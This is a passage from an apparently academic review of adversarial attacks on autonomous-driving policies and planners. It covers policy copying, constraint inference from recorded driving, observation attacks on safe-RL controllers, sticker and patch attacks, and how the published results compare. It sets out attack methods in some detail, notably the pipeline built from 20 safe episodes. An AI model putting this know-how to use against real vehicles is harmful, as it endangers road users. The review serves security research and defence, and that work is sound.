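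The attack required access to the planners' parameters and took one to two seconds per image, too slow to keep up with a planner that chooses a new trajectory ten times a second. The benchmark scores planned trajectories in traffic that doesn't react, and the planners had no separate safety check on the trajectory they chose. The figures therefore show how often the planners produced bad plans, and a complete vehicle might not carry out all of them.

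Motional's IRL-trained scorer also picks from a list of candidates. Since its planner controls only speed, an attack on the scores could make the car brake or accelerate wrongly but not leave its path. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) searches for the trajectory with the highest learned score instead of choosing from a fixed list. That search might find a wrongly scored trajectory that a fixed list would not have included.

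Planners can also fail on inputs that score very highly on measures of perception quality. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, found such inputs for two planners in CARLA. These inputs were isolated, so an attacker would have to produce the errors precisely. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (2020) describes an adversary that changes the planner's optimisation problem without false inputs, just by moving, because the planner has to avoid it.

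Some systems run IRL while driving. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses it to infer how another driver balances safety, efficiency and comfort, and can update the estimate as that driver moves, so every manoeuvre by the other car serves as a demonstration. A hostile driver could yield several times until the estimate settles and then cut in, though no one has reported testing this against such a system.

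## What recorded driving reveals to an attacker

Recordings of driving can also help an attacker who can't change them. If a policy's parameters are secret, the attacker can use recordings to copy the policy, infer the reward it maximises, or infer a constraint it was trained to satisfy.

Suppose a car always waits in a motorway queue, although the hard shoulder is empty. An attacker who copies its policy can predict that it will wait next time. An attacker who infers its reward, as in the previous section, can also predict how long a delay would make it use the hard shoulder. If the attacker infers a constraint instead, the prediction is that the car will never use the hard shoulder, however long the delay.

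An attacker can use recorded driving to infer a copy of the driving policy, a reward function or a constraint. The copy's gradients show how to change the car's action, but not which action is dangerous. With a reward function, the attacker has something to minimise, but doing so may only make the car stand still. A constraint identifies what the car is supposed never to do.

### Copying the policy

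*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) used imitation learning to copy RL policies and then attack the originals. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) assumed an attacker who can run the victim and see its inputs and actions, but doesn't know its parameters, action probabilities or training algorithm.

The attack first identified the algorithm used to train the victim. A recurrent network learned to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions, using 50 policies trained with each of five algorithms. On Cart-Pole, a simple balancing task, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GAIL then trained a copy of the victim, with the victim in the role of the human expert. The copy could earn as much reward as the victim when it was trained with the right algorithm, but rarely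 did otherwise.

FGSM changes fooled the victim more often in Pong when the copy used the same algorithm as the victim, as Huang and colleagues had found with their surrogates. But Kalra, Patil and colleagues found in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) that attacks also transfer between different imitation-learning algorithms, so an attacker may not need an exact copy.

A copy is least reliable outside the situations the attacker has recorded. Chen and colleagues trained some victim policies to respond in a set way to five artificial states, as hidden proof of ownership. The copies matched these policies in normal play but not in the artificial states.

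An attacker who follows a road car can see it steer and brake, but not the inputs its policy received. Someone with access to the car's internal data could record both the inputs and the actions. The attacker may not need much recorded driving. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) describes a method that learned competent lane changes in SUMO from 30 minutes of demonstrations.

### Inferring what the car avoids

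Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the limits that a driver respects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most methods assume the reward is known, because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same recordings. A common version adds one factor to the maximum-entropy formula:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp\big(R(\xi)\big)\,F(\xi)}{Z}$$

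$F(\xi)$ is 1 if the trajectory $\xi$ is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Training searches for the prohibitions that make the recordings most probable, favoring those that forbid as little as possible.

Suppose using the hard shoulder earns a reward of 10, waiting earns 9 and reversing to the last exit earns 4. Without prohibitions, the formula gives the hard shoulder a probability of 73%, so the chance that 20 recordings would all omit it is about four in a trillion. A ban on using the hard shoulder explains its absence far better. Reversing has a probability of only 0.2%, so there is a 96% chance that all 20 recordings would omit it even if it were allowed. The method therefore finds limits that reduce the driver's reward, but can miss limits on actions that drivers would rarely choose anyway.

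A penalty in the reward could explain the same driving, but it would carry over differently to new situations. In an example from Liu and colleagues that fits the queue, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the value of using the hard shoulder to 8.5, so the car waits. If a longer queue lowers the value of waiting to 8, the car takes the hard shoulder, whereas a car with a constraint against using it still waits.

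*How To Not Drive* (2021) adapts constraint inference to driving, where states and actions are continuous and traffic moves. Such methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers observe. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore trained artificial drivers to obey known limits. They used a simulator built from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The limits included a top speed of 40 metres per second and a distance of at least 20 metres from other cars.

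Four methods inferred these limits from the artificial drivers. The policies trained with the inferred limits still broke the speed limit in 14% to 33% of drives and the distance limit in 19% to 41%. In a separate robot test, violations rose when the demonstrations contained more of them. The inferred limits are too imprecise for a developer who wants a safe car, but an attacker may need to know only roughly how to make the driving more dangerous.

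### An attack built from 20 safe episodes

A team from the University of Notre Dame and Washington State University used constraint inference in this way. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked policies trained by safe RL, which maximises the reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task, including its reward. With these, the attacker trains three networks:

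- **A constraint score** learns to output −1 for situations in the recordings and +1 for situations that the attacker's own learner reaches in the simulator.
- **A surrogate policy** is that learner. It practises the task while trying to avoid situations with a high score, so its behaviour should become more like the safe behaviour in the recordings.
- **A dynamics model** predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. It learns from the recordings alone.

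At each step, the attacker reads the true observation $o$ and looks for the change $\delta$, within the perturbation budget, that maximises

$$\hat{c}\Big(f\big(o,\ \hat{\pi}(o+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate policy, $f$ the dynamics model and $\hat c$ the constraint score. The surrogate receives the altered observation, but the dynamics model receives the true one, because the attack doesn't alter the road. PGD runs for 25 steps, backpropagating through all three networks at each step. The attacker then sends the altered observation to the victim, without having tested any changes on the victim beforehand.

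Suppose the recorded car never exceeds 10 kilometres per hour and is now travelling at 9.9. If the attacker lowers the reported speed, the surrogate accelerates, the dynamics model predicts 10.1, and the score rises. The attack works if the victim reacts to the false speed roughly as the surrogate does.

The constraint score is trained without examples of actual violations. It measures whether a situation is more typical of the attacker's learner than of the safe recordings, and the learner's driving may differ from the recordings for harmless reasons.

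### Results on the robot tasks

Four of the five victims controlled a simulated car or drone that had to stay inside a boundary, and two of these tasks also had a speed limit. The table shows the average number of steps per episode in which the victim broke these limits. Each episode lasted up to 300 steps.

| Task | Budgets | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
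| CarRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.2 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |

Including the driving map, there are 15 combinations of task and budget. In 12 of them, the attack caused more violations than every baseline with equal access, but those baselines were only random noise, which is a weak comparison. Noise caused more violations than the attack in the other three, which were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller budgets. In 7 of the 15, the attack also beat two methods that used the victim's own critics.

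A tougher test replaced the constraint score with simpler measures of how far a situation is from the recordings. Attacks using the constraint score did more damage than those using the best of these measures in 9 of 12 robot conditions, so inferring the constraints contributes something to the attack.

Recordings of other policies can work about as well as the victim's own. Fan, Jiang and colleagues trained more victims on the robot tasks and attacked them using recordings of other safe policies for the same task. The median damage was 1.03 times that from the victim's own recordings. These tests also suggest that 12 out of 15 overstates how often the attack beats random noise. It did so in only 19 of 33 conditions with the victims' own recordings, and in 25 with other policies' recordings.

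### Results on the driving map

The fifth victim drove on one map in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a speed limit of 10 kilometres per hour. It exceeded the limit for an average of 0.01 steps per episode without an attack, 7.7 steps under attack at a budget of 0.003, and 11.9 steps at 0.007. The attack beat the two critic-based methods at all three budgets.

The return fell only slightly, from 256.5 without an attack to between 246.7 and 255.8 with one, so an engineer who monitored only the return would probably miss the speeding.

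However, 11.9 steps is little more than 1% of a full 1,001-step episode, and the safety cost counts only speeding. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but don't add to the safety cost. The MetaDrive result therefore shows that recordings can help an attacker make a car break a speed limit, but it doesn't show that they can help make the car crash.

### A small robot on an indoor track

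The team also attacked a real wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy received 128 numbers that a neural network had computed from the camera image, along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker altered these numbers inside the computer and didn't try to manipulate what the camera recorded.

The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 segments, typically after 93 of the 300 steps. The robot never left the track in 20 segments without an attack or in 5 with random noise. Two older attacks, computed on the same surrogate but aimed only at changing the action as much as possible, drove it off in 10 of 25 segments, so the inferred constraint helped the attacker outside the simulator too. When the attacker could use the victim's own gradients, the robot left the track in all 5 segments. Keeping those gradients secret therefore gave the robot little protection here.

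### Spoiling the recordings

A developer could try to protect a policy by corrupting the recordings before publishing them. Fan, Jiang and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions, or replaced 25% or 50% of the episodes with random behaviour. They then retrained the attacker's networks on the corrupted recordings and attacked the original victim. They tested five versions at three budgets on each of three robot tasks, but not on the driving map.

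| Task | Violations relative to an attack with clean recordings |
|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.71 to 1.25 times as many |
| DroneCircle | Fewer in 14 of 15 tests, down to 0.15 times as many |
| DroneRun | 0.16 to 25 times as many |

In DroneRun, corruption made the attack more harmful to the victim at the two smaller budgets. Random noise had already done more harm than the clean attack at those budgets, so the less accurate attack may have done more harm because it was more random.

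Corrupting the recordings also failed to hide the constraint. It increased the errors of the surrogate and the dynamics model by up to a factor of 100, but in CarCircle the constraint score became better at distinguishing the recordings from the learner's behaviour. Corruption worked best in DroneCircle, but there it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users. A policy trained to imitate the corrupted recordings earned at most 387, compared with 740 for one trained on clean recordings. Regularising the victim reduced the damage from the attack more consistently than corrupting the recordings did.

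### Making the victim do something in particular

An attacker may want to cause a specific behaviour rather than just any violation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) gives the example of a car that slows down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion. Such an attack may barely reduce the victim's reward.

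In this attack, the attacker uses demonstrations to specify how it wants the victim to behave. Like the learned attack on simulated robots described earlier, the method trains a policy to alter the victim's observations and doesn't need the victim's parameters. Unlike that attack, it gives the policy a higher reward when the victim's behaviour is more similar to the demonstrations, as measured by a discriminator like the one in GAIL. In one version, the attacker doesn't see which actions the victim chooses, only what happens after them.

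The experiments used simulated robot arms with 20 demonstrations per task, though four demonstrations worked nearly as well. Under the version of the attack that hides the actions, a policy trained to open a window scored 4,036 at closing it. A policy trained to close the window scored 4,543, and random noise scored 947. The reverse attack, which tried to make a window-closing policy open the window, failed with a score of 557 out of 4,508. The method is also weak against policies that receive images, and the paper has no driving experiment.

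Yamabe and colleagues contrast their method with a 2024 attack by Bai and colleagues that uses preference-based RL. That attack derives the attacker's aim from comparisons between behaviours, but it needs the victim's parameters.

| Attack | What it produces | Examples needed | Access to the victim beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A copy of the policy | The victim's inputs and actions | Must run it |
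| Bai and colleagues | A chosen behaviour | Comparisons between behaviours | Must know its parameters |
| Yamabe and colleagues | A chosen behaviour | 4 to 20 episodes of that behaviour | Must run it on altered inputs |
| Fan, Jiang and colleagues | A broken constraint | 20 episodes of safe behaviour | None |

### What published driving data adds

Fan, Jiang and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit demonstrations released for safety research. This is plausible for road vehicles, but the evidence does not establish it. Their recordings contained observations and actions in the victim's format and came from the simulator in which the victim drove. A dataset such as highD contains the paths of human-driven cars, recorded from above. An attacker would have to convert these paths into the observations the policy receives, and nobody has tested whether constraints inferred from human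 drivers work against an RL policy.

The attacker also needs a matching simulator. Published data can supply part of it, as Liu, Luo and colleagues made 3,041 motorway scenarios from highD. However, the other cars in those scenarios only replay their recorded paths. Fan, Jiang and colleagues did not test an attack prepared with the wrong dynamics. Finally, the attacker must read and rewrite the policy's observation at every step, which requires a break-in.

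Recordings may also matter less in driving than in other tasks, because the most important constraints are public. An attacker doesn't need 20 episodes to learn that a car should avoid collisions and obey the speed limit. Recordings could reveal subtler limits, such as the gap that a particular policy keeps, and help to train the surrogate and the dynamics model. But an attacker with a good simulator could train a safe policy in it and record that policy instead. Withholding datasets would therefore remove what an attacker can most easily replace, while access to the observations would remain harder to obtain.

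## How the weaknesses compare with those of supervised perception models

Most attacks on driving policies began as attacks on classifiers, and a survey by Demontis and colleagues dates when each type was first used against RL. Researchers altered spam emails to get them past filters in 2004 and 2005, and the first comparable attacks on RL appeared in 2017. Poisoning attacks on RL came five years after a 2012 attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier older than deep networks. Backdoor attacks on classifiers appeared in 2017, and on RL in 2020. The survey found no attempts to work out whether a particular recording was in an RL policy's training data, or to slow a policy down with inputs that take unusually long to process, although researchers have done both to supervised networks. A delay could matter a great deal in a car whose policy has to choose an action ten times a second.

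Attack methods transfer easily between supervised perception models and learned driving policies because both are usually neural networks with usable gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works the same way whether a network learned from labels or from rewards, and tiny changes to many pixels add up in both a traffic-sign classifier and a Q-network. If one kind of model is more vulnerable in practice, it is probably because of how its output is used, what happens next, or how it was trained.

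### What changes when the output is an action

An attack on a sign classifier succeeds if the network outputs anything other than the correct label. Driving policies are harder to attack in this respect, because a car approaching a slower vehicle has no single correct action. It could brake gently, brake harder or change lanes, and all three might be fine, so an attack that merely changes the action may do no harm. The attacker has to find out which actions are dangerous, usually by training in a simulator. Testing is also harder, because misread signs can be counted from a set of labelled images, whereas judging whether a changed action was a mistake requires simulating what follows.

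Errors that alter later inputs mostly help the attacker. For example, a false observation might make a car on a straight road follow a slight curve, with a radius of one kilometre, at 20 metres per second. The car would be 0.2 metres off its line after one second, 0.8 after two and 1.8 after three. By then the camera's view may be rare in the training data, so the policy may make errors of its own. An attacker can plan for this. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), an attack planned over several steps did significantly more damage than a step-by-step attack with the same resources.

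When a detector is tested on a set of photographs, its mistake on one doesn't change the next. In a moving car, if the detector misses a lane marking and the car drifts, the next image will be different. This difference between perception models and driving policies therefore comes partly from how they are tested and only partly from the networks themselves.

A small change to a policy's input may also leave its action unchanged, which makes the policy harder to attack. He and Mori (2024) tested a simple driving system based on Q-learning and found it robust to manipulated sensor readings but vulnerable to changes made directly to its actions. The system had only five steering angles to choose from, so a small error in a reading usually didn't change its choice. This protection depends on the gaps between the action values. Huang and colleagues attacked Atari policies that also chose from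 a short list of actions, but changes too small to see still sharply lowered their scores.

Continuous steering can absorb changes in another way. In the simulated cars of Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, the steering command at each step is a weighted average:

$$a_t = 0.1\,(u_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the adjustment the driving system outputs and $\delta_t$ is what the attacker adds. If the attacker adds the same amount at every step and the driving system doesn't respond, 10% of it reaches the steering after one step, 41% after five and 65% after ten. With steps of a tenth of a second, a disturbance that lasts one step has little effect, but most of a disturbance that lasts a second reaches the steering. A sign classifier's network doesn't smooth its input over time like this, though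 the software around it may average its results over several images.

The policy can also recover in later steps if its next observations reveal the error. If the car drifts to the right, for example, the next observation shows its new position, and the policy can steer back. Wu and colleagues point out that a car under a steering attack can also still brake. A misread speed limit is harder to recover from because the next image may not reveal the mistake. The attacker can prevent recovery by continuing to falsify the observations, or by delaying the attack until there is no time left to recover, as in the attacks on the simulated left turn.

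The last difference is in training. A supervised network learns from a fixed set of examples, so if 5% of them are poisoned, that share stays the same throughout training. Deng and colleagues describe backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers. When more than 5% of the training images were poisoned, the classifiers gave the attacker's answer on over 95% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on the whole test set stayed above 99%.

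An RL policy collects its own training examples, so an attacker who changes its behaviour early also changes what it learns from later. If false rewards make the car avoid a junction, it gathers little further experience there that could correct the error. Collecting its own examples can also help the policy, because it can learn to recover from mistakes it makes in training, whereas a cloned policy is trained mostly on good driving. In offline RL the recordings are fixed, so this difference from supervised learning largely disappears.

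Only experiments can establish how much each of these effects matters. Few have tested two kinds of model against the same attack, and those few address somewhat different questions.

### Lane detection and steering in one system

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*. Its simulated car uses one network to find the lane in the camera image and another to predict a steering angle from the image and the detected lane. The attacks used FGSM and PGD with full knowledge of the networks, and entered the system at different points. In one version, the steering network also received the image altered to fool the lane detector.

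Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger budgets to have a similar effect. Input changes that followed the gradient could increase the steering error by orders of magnitude, but random noise of the same size hardly changed the steering predictions.

This is good evidence that the network closest to the controls can be the easiest to exploit. A false lane can move the car only through the steering network, which also receives the camera image, while an attack on the steering network targets it directly. But the thesis doesn't present the steering network as an RL policy, so the result concerns the network's position in the system and can't be attributed to RL.

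### Three planners on an Audi Q8

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, from a team at the technical university in Ingolstadt, moved the comparison onto a full-size car. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* compares three planners that ran on an Audi Q8 as it drove through three crossings. The car had lidar, six cameras and precise positioning. Ordinary perception software converted the sensor data into 97 numbers:

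- four for the car's own motion
- three for its position relative to the lane and the lane's curvature
- eighty for the ten nearest road users
- ten flags that indicate which of those road users are real and which are empty slots.

Each planner turned these numbers into a path of 20 points. Two learned by behaviour cloning, one with a simple network and the other with a transformer, which weighs the relevance of each road user. The third, labelled IRL, used the same simple network but added a GAIL-style discriminator to its training.

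The attacks changed every number by up to 0.05, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. Without an attack, the planned paths had average and final errors of only 0.047 to 0.078 metres. The table gives the distance in metres between the last point planned under attack and the recorded path.

| Crossing | Attack | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, transformer | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FGSM | 1.90 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
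| 2 | FGSM | 1.92 | 1.93 | 2.95 |
| 3 | FGSM | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| 1 | PGD | 5.30 | 6.80 | 5.85 |
| 2 | PGD | 7.99 | 5.36 | 7.97 |
| 3 | PGD | 5.88 | 6.81 | 5.27 |

IRL gave no consistent protection. Under FGSM it had the largest final error at every crossing, although two of the three differences were tiny. Under PGD its error was the middle of the three at the first crossing, almost tied for the largest at the second, and the smallest at the third. Averaged over the crossings, the PGD errors are 6.39 metres for the simple cloned network, 6.32 for the transformer and 6.36 for IRL. The paper describes the simple cloned network as the most affected by PGD, but according to its figures this is true only at the second crossing.

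There was little reason to expect IRL to do much better, because all three planners were trained so similarly. They learned to reproduce the recorded path with the same supervised loss, and the IRL planner added the discriminator's output as a further training signal. It also used the same network architecture as the simple cloned planner. A planner that first infers a reward and then searches for a good path, like Motional's, could behave quite differently under attack.

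The budget is a bigger problem because the team applied 0.05 to the raw numbers without scaling them. This repeats the earlier problem of mixed units, since the same budget allows a change of 5 centimetres in another car's position and about 3 degrees in a heading.

The 0.05 budget may matter most for lane curvature. If curvature is measured per metre, as is usual, a change of 0.05 can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A car that followed this bend at 10 metres per second would be nearly 10 metres from the straight path after two seconds, which is about the time that twenty points cover at the recordings' rate of ten per second. A planner that relied on the false curvature could therefore produce errors as large as those in the table with no other input changed. This is a guess, since the team left attacks on individual inputs for future work. If it is right, the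 8-metre error mainly shows that planners follow the map, as they are supposed to.

The tests were also open-loop, meaning that the car computed each path but never followed it. The 8 metres is therefore the error at the end of a plan. A real car would follow only the start of a plan before making a new one. It might then correct the error, or errors might accumulate if the attack continued. All three models are planners that receive the output of perception software, so the study can't show whether planning is easier to attack than perception. It shows only that the three planners looked equally good without an attack and stayed roughly equal under one, and that adding a GAIL-style objective didn't make the planner robust.

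### Steering interference in three kinds of driving system

Wu and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed the whole driving system. Their simulated car travels along a motorway at 16 metres per second and has to overtake six cars moving at 6 metres per second. While the car is passing another vehicle, the attacker adds a limited amount to the steering adjustment to try to cause a side collision. The attacker uses RL to learn when and how to do this, without access to the driving system's internals. Its input comes from either its own camera or a motion sensor hidden in the car.

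The three systems were a modular one, in which a planner sets a path and a feedback controller follows it; an end-to-end RL policy that receives images; and a "feature-fused" RL policy that receives eight numbers, including the direction of the next point on the path and the car's deviation from it. None of them collided without an attack. Wu and colleagues found that each system failed differently:

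- The modular system coped well with weak interference but was highly susceptible to strong interference.
- The end-to-end policy followed the path less precisely, even without an attack, but withstood strong interference better.
- The feature-fused policy stayed stable under weak interference and then deteriorated sharply once the attack passed a threshold.

The end-to-end policy resisted strong interference better, but it was still unsafe. At the largest budget, the camera-guided attack cut its driving reward by 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28, and the car usually hit the first vehicle it tried to pass.

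In an earlier version of the experiment, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared only the modular system and the end-to-end policy, and judged the modular system more resilient. They measured the attacker's effort as the average amount of interference per step. Successful attacks became more common than failed ones at an effort of about 0.6 for the modular system and 0.5 for the end-to-end policy. A successful attack took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular system and 0.87 seconds against the policy. They credited the modular system's resilience to its feedback controller, which corrects deviations from the path immediately, and suspected that the policy traded some precision for speed because its reward covered both.

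With ten runs at each budget, a difference of 0.1 in effort is weak evidence. In both papers, feedback control handles small disturbances well. Their results for large disturbances differ, even though the papers share a simulator, a task and several researchers, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Neither experiment tests perception. The attacker interfered with the steering after the driving system had made its decision, so the attacker didn't have to fool a camera or a detector. The end-to-end policy received images from CARLA's segmentation camera, in which the simulator has already labelled each pixel as road, vehicle and so on, so there was no perception network to target. The two RL policies, one given images and the other eight numbers, failed in different ways, which suggests that dividing driving systems only by whether they use RL is too crude.

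### When a fooled detector changes the driving

There is far more physical evidence for attacks on supervised perception models than for attacks on learned driving policies. Deng and colleagues collected experiments in which researchers printed altered signs, stickers or billboards and photographed them or drove past them.

| What the attack targeted | What the attacker made | Result |
|---|---|---|
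| Traffic-sign classifier | A poster that covers the sign | Misread in 100% of cases in a road test |
| Traffic-sign classifier | Stickers on the sign | Misread in 84.8% of cases in a road test |
| Object detector | A printed sign | 93% success, or 87% when the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance |
| Image classifier, without access to its parameters | A printed patch | Average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2% |
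| End-to-end steering network | A roadside billboard | Steering prediction wrong by up to 19 degrees |

These figures show that a pattern can survive printing and still work at different distances, from different angles and in daylight. Hardly any attack on an RL driving policy has had to do this. But the figures measure only the output of one network. Only the billboard row concerns a driving command, and it reports a predicted steering angle. Deng and colleagues warn that a successful attack on one sensor or network need not make the whole system choose the wrong action. For example, if a car combines a camera detector with a lidar detector, fooling one of them may not affect the final result.

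The survey's tests on production cars targeted the sensors. An ultrasonic jammer stopped the parking systems of four vehicles from detecting obstacles, and electromagnetic waves disrupted the radar of a Tesla with Autopilot. These attacks work regardless of what the neural network has learned, so they are poor evidence about the network's weaknesses.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving systems from a public competition in the CARLA simulator, without changing the systems' code (*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*). The attacker knows the parameters of the network that processes the camera images and can place one printed patch on the road, a sign or a building, but can't tamper with the other sensors and doesn't know how the rest of the system works. To make the patch realistic, the team projected it into each camera view at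 the right size and angle, blurred it and adjusted its colours for the simulator's lighting.

The patches could make the networks produce wrong outputs, but these didn't always change how the car drove. If the predicted path points too far away from the next GPS target, a rule in two of the three systems discards the predicted direction and steers the car towards the target instead. Controllers that convert a path into steering and throttle can also reduce the effect of a wrong output. Patches designed to stop the car often worked across different systems, whereas patches designed to steer it needed more tailoring to each one. That makes sense, because a rule that checks the car's direction does nothing to prevent a false stop. However, Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS rules caused driving errors without any attack.

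Prediction and planning modules can pass on errors from perception. A 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, found that these modules lacked checks on the perception output they received. An attacker could distort that output by placing ordinary objects in chosen positions, causing wrong predictions of how other road users would move and then hazardous plans. The thesis also describes an attack on map-building networks, which tend to predict symmetrical roads, such as a straight road or a crossroads, where the real road forks or merges. An attacker can exploit that tendency with a flashlight or a patch at the roadside and make the car plan an unsafe path.

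Whether a false detection causes a dangerous manoeuvre depends on the software between the perception model and the vehicle's controls. When a separate controller or safety layer carries out the manoeuvre an RL policy chooses, the outcome also depends on that controller or layer. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues also measured how attacks affect driving. They tested camera blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the images, and digitally added ghost objects.

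### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The 84.8% for stickers on signs and the 96% collision rate that Fan and colleagues reported for a policy at a left turn measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that the policy is slightly easier to attack.

Suppose a sticker makes a network misread a stop sign in 90% of images. Suppose also that the car records 40 images as it approaches the sign and stops if the network reads any of them correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 readings are wrong is $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, so the car nearly always stops. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the network misreads either every image on an approach or none of them, so the car runs the sign 90% of the time, even though the error rate per image is the same.

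A collision also requires an obstacle in the car's path. If another vehicle is crossing on one approach in ten, the collision rate is between 0.15% and 9%, so a network that misreads nine images in ten could cause very few crashes or many.

A policy's figures can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating an attack's effect. One attack altered only two or three observations in an episode of up to 30 steps, yet caused collisions in 96% of episodes. It would look minor if measured by the share of decisions it interfered with, as a perception study might measure it. Even perfect information about detection errors wouldn't show whether a planner will fail, since Sadeghi and colleagues found planners that failed on inputs with very high perception scores.

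The attacks also require different kinds of access, which skews the comparison. Placing the sticker takes a ladder, whereas Fan and colleagues' attacker has to change numbers inside the car. Perception models might look more vulnerable in practice only because their inputs are easier to reach. An RL policy that receives camera images directly would be just as exposed.

### Two surveys, two kinds of evidence

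In a 2021 survey, when research on attacks against learned driving was mostly about perception, Deng and colleagues listed 14 adversarial attacks on driving-related networks. Researchers had tried five of these in the physical world, four on traffic-sign recognition and one on an end-to-end steering network. Deng and colleagues named deep RL and lidar as targets that researchers still had to examine, and also called for attacks on complete systems such as Apollo and Autoware.

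The updated survey by Demontis and colleagues shows that the gap has partly closed. It lists about 50 attacks on RL and discusses 13 studies of attacks on driving or traffic systems. The studies cover false rewards, painted roads, backdoors and cars that cooperate by radio. But most of the experiments still take place in simulators, and only a few use changes that an attacker could make in the physical world. The experiments largely leave out sensor noise, delays, weather and the time needed to compute an attack. According to the survey, very few defences have been tested in driving, and none on a real vehicle.

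Perception studies often use real objects and cameras but measure only the network's output. RL studies usually follow the car until it crashes or arrives, but in a simulator and often with an attacker who can edit the input directly. There are many reports of fooled sign classifiers and few road tests of RL policies, partly because researchers have had longer to attack classifiers and a printed sign costs much less than an automated car. This imbalance doesn't prove that perception is the weaker part or that RL policies are safe.

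Newer work only slightly changes this picture. The Audi study used a real car but didn't let the planners drive it. The previous section's attack on a small wheeled robot did change how a real machine drove, but the attacker worked from inside the robot's computer.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison needs to keep the vehicle, the attacker's access and the limit on how much the attacker can change the input the same across trials, and to measure the outcome while the system drives. The test could use a simulated car in which a network detects other vehicles in camera images, a planner chooses the manoeuvre and an ordinary controller carries it out. The attacker may alter only the camera image, for example by at most 8/255 per pixel. The tester then varies whether the planner is an RL policy or a set of written rules, and whether the attack aims to cause detection errors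 or collisions.

Invented collision rates show how to read the results.

| Aim of the attack | RL planner | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 2% |
| Cause as many detection errors as possible | 10% | 10% |
| Cause a collision, case A | 40% | 12% |
| Cause a collision, case B | 40% | 40% |

In case A, an attack on the same detector with the same budget does far more harm when the planner is an RL policy, so the extra weakness lies in the policy. In case B, the attacker can cause a crash with either planner, which suggests that the weakness lies in the detector or something else the two systems share. Counting only detection errors would not distinguish the two cases. Adding a planner trained by behaviour cloning, with the same network architecture as the RL policy, would show whether the policy's weakness comes from RL or from using a neural network to plan.

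Equal access is hard to arrange because written rules often have no useful gradient. A gradient-based attack would therefore make them look safer than they are. The attacker should also try a method that needs only trial runs, with the same number of runs against each planner. The planners should have similar collision rates before the attack, or the test may only show which ones already drove badly. A very cautious planner could still avoid collisions by hardly moving, so the tester should record how often the car completes its route.

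To compare an attack on the image with an attack on the planner's list of positions, the tester has to express both budgets in physical units. If the image attack can shift the reported distance of a van by at most 3 metres, the attack on the list should have the same limit. The budget of 0.05 in the Audi study does not meet this requirement, because no one has shown that an attack on the sensors could produce a false curvature that large.

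Distinguishing a collision rate of 10% from one of 15% takes roughly 680 episodes per condition, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used 100 or fewer. Running more episodes can't make up for testing only one trained policy, because two policies trained in the same way may differ more than the methods being compared. Each condition therefore needs several separately trained policies and several separately trained attackers.

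The simulator should also include the sensor noise, delays and limits on computing time that Demontis and colleagues found missing. They caution that CARLA still simplifies the sensors and the vehicle's motion, and they recommend tests with real hardware. A car like the Audi could be an intermediate step. The team could place a printed pattern beside the road and leave the 97 numbers unaltered. The recordings would then show which errors the perception software passes to the planners, without the car ever having to follow a bad plan.

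## Defences and how well they have held up

A developer can train a policy to react less to small changes in its input, calculate how much such changes could alter its actions, or add checks outside the policy. Each approach has a drawback, often slower or worse driving when nobody is attacking.

| Defence | What it changes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-adversarial regularisation | The training objective | Usually nothing about a whole drive | Worse clean driving if the penalty is too strong |
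| Adversarial training | The experience the policy learns from | Nothing about attacks it hasn't met | More training, which can become unstable |
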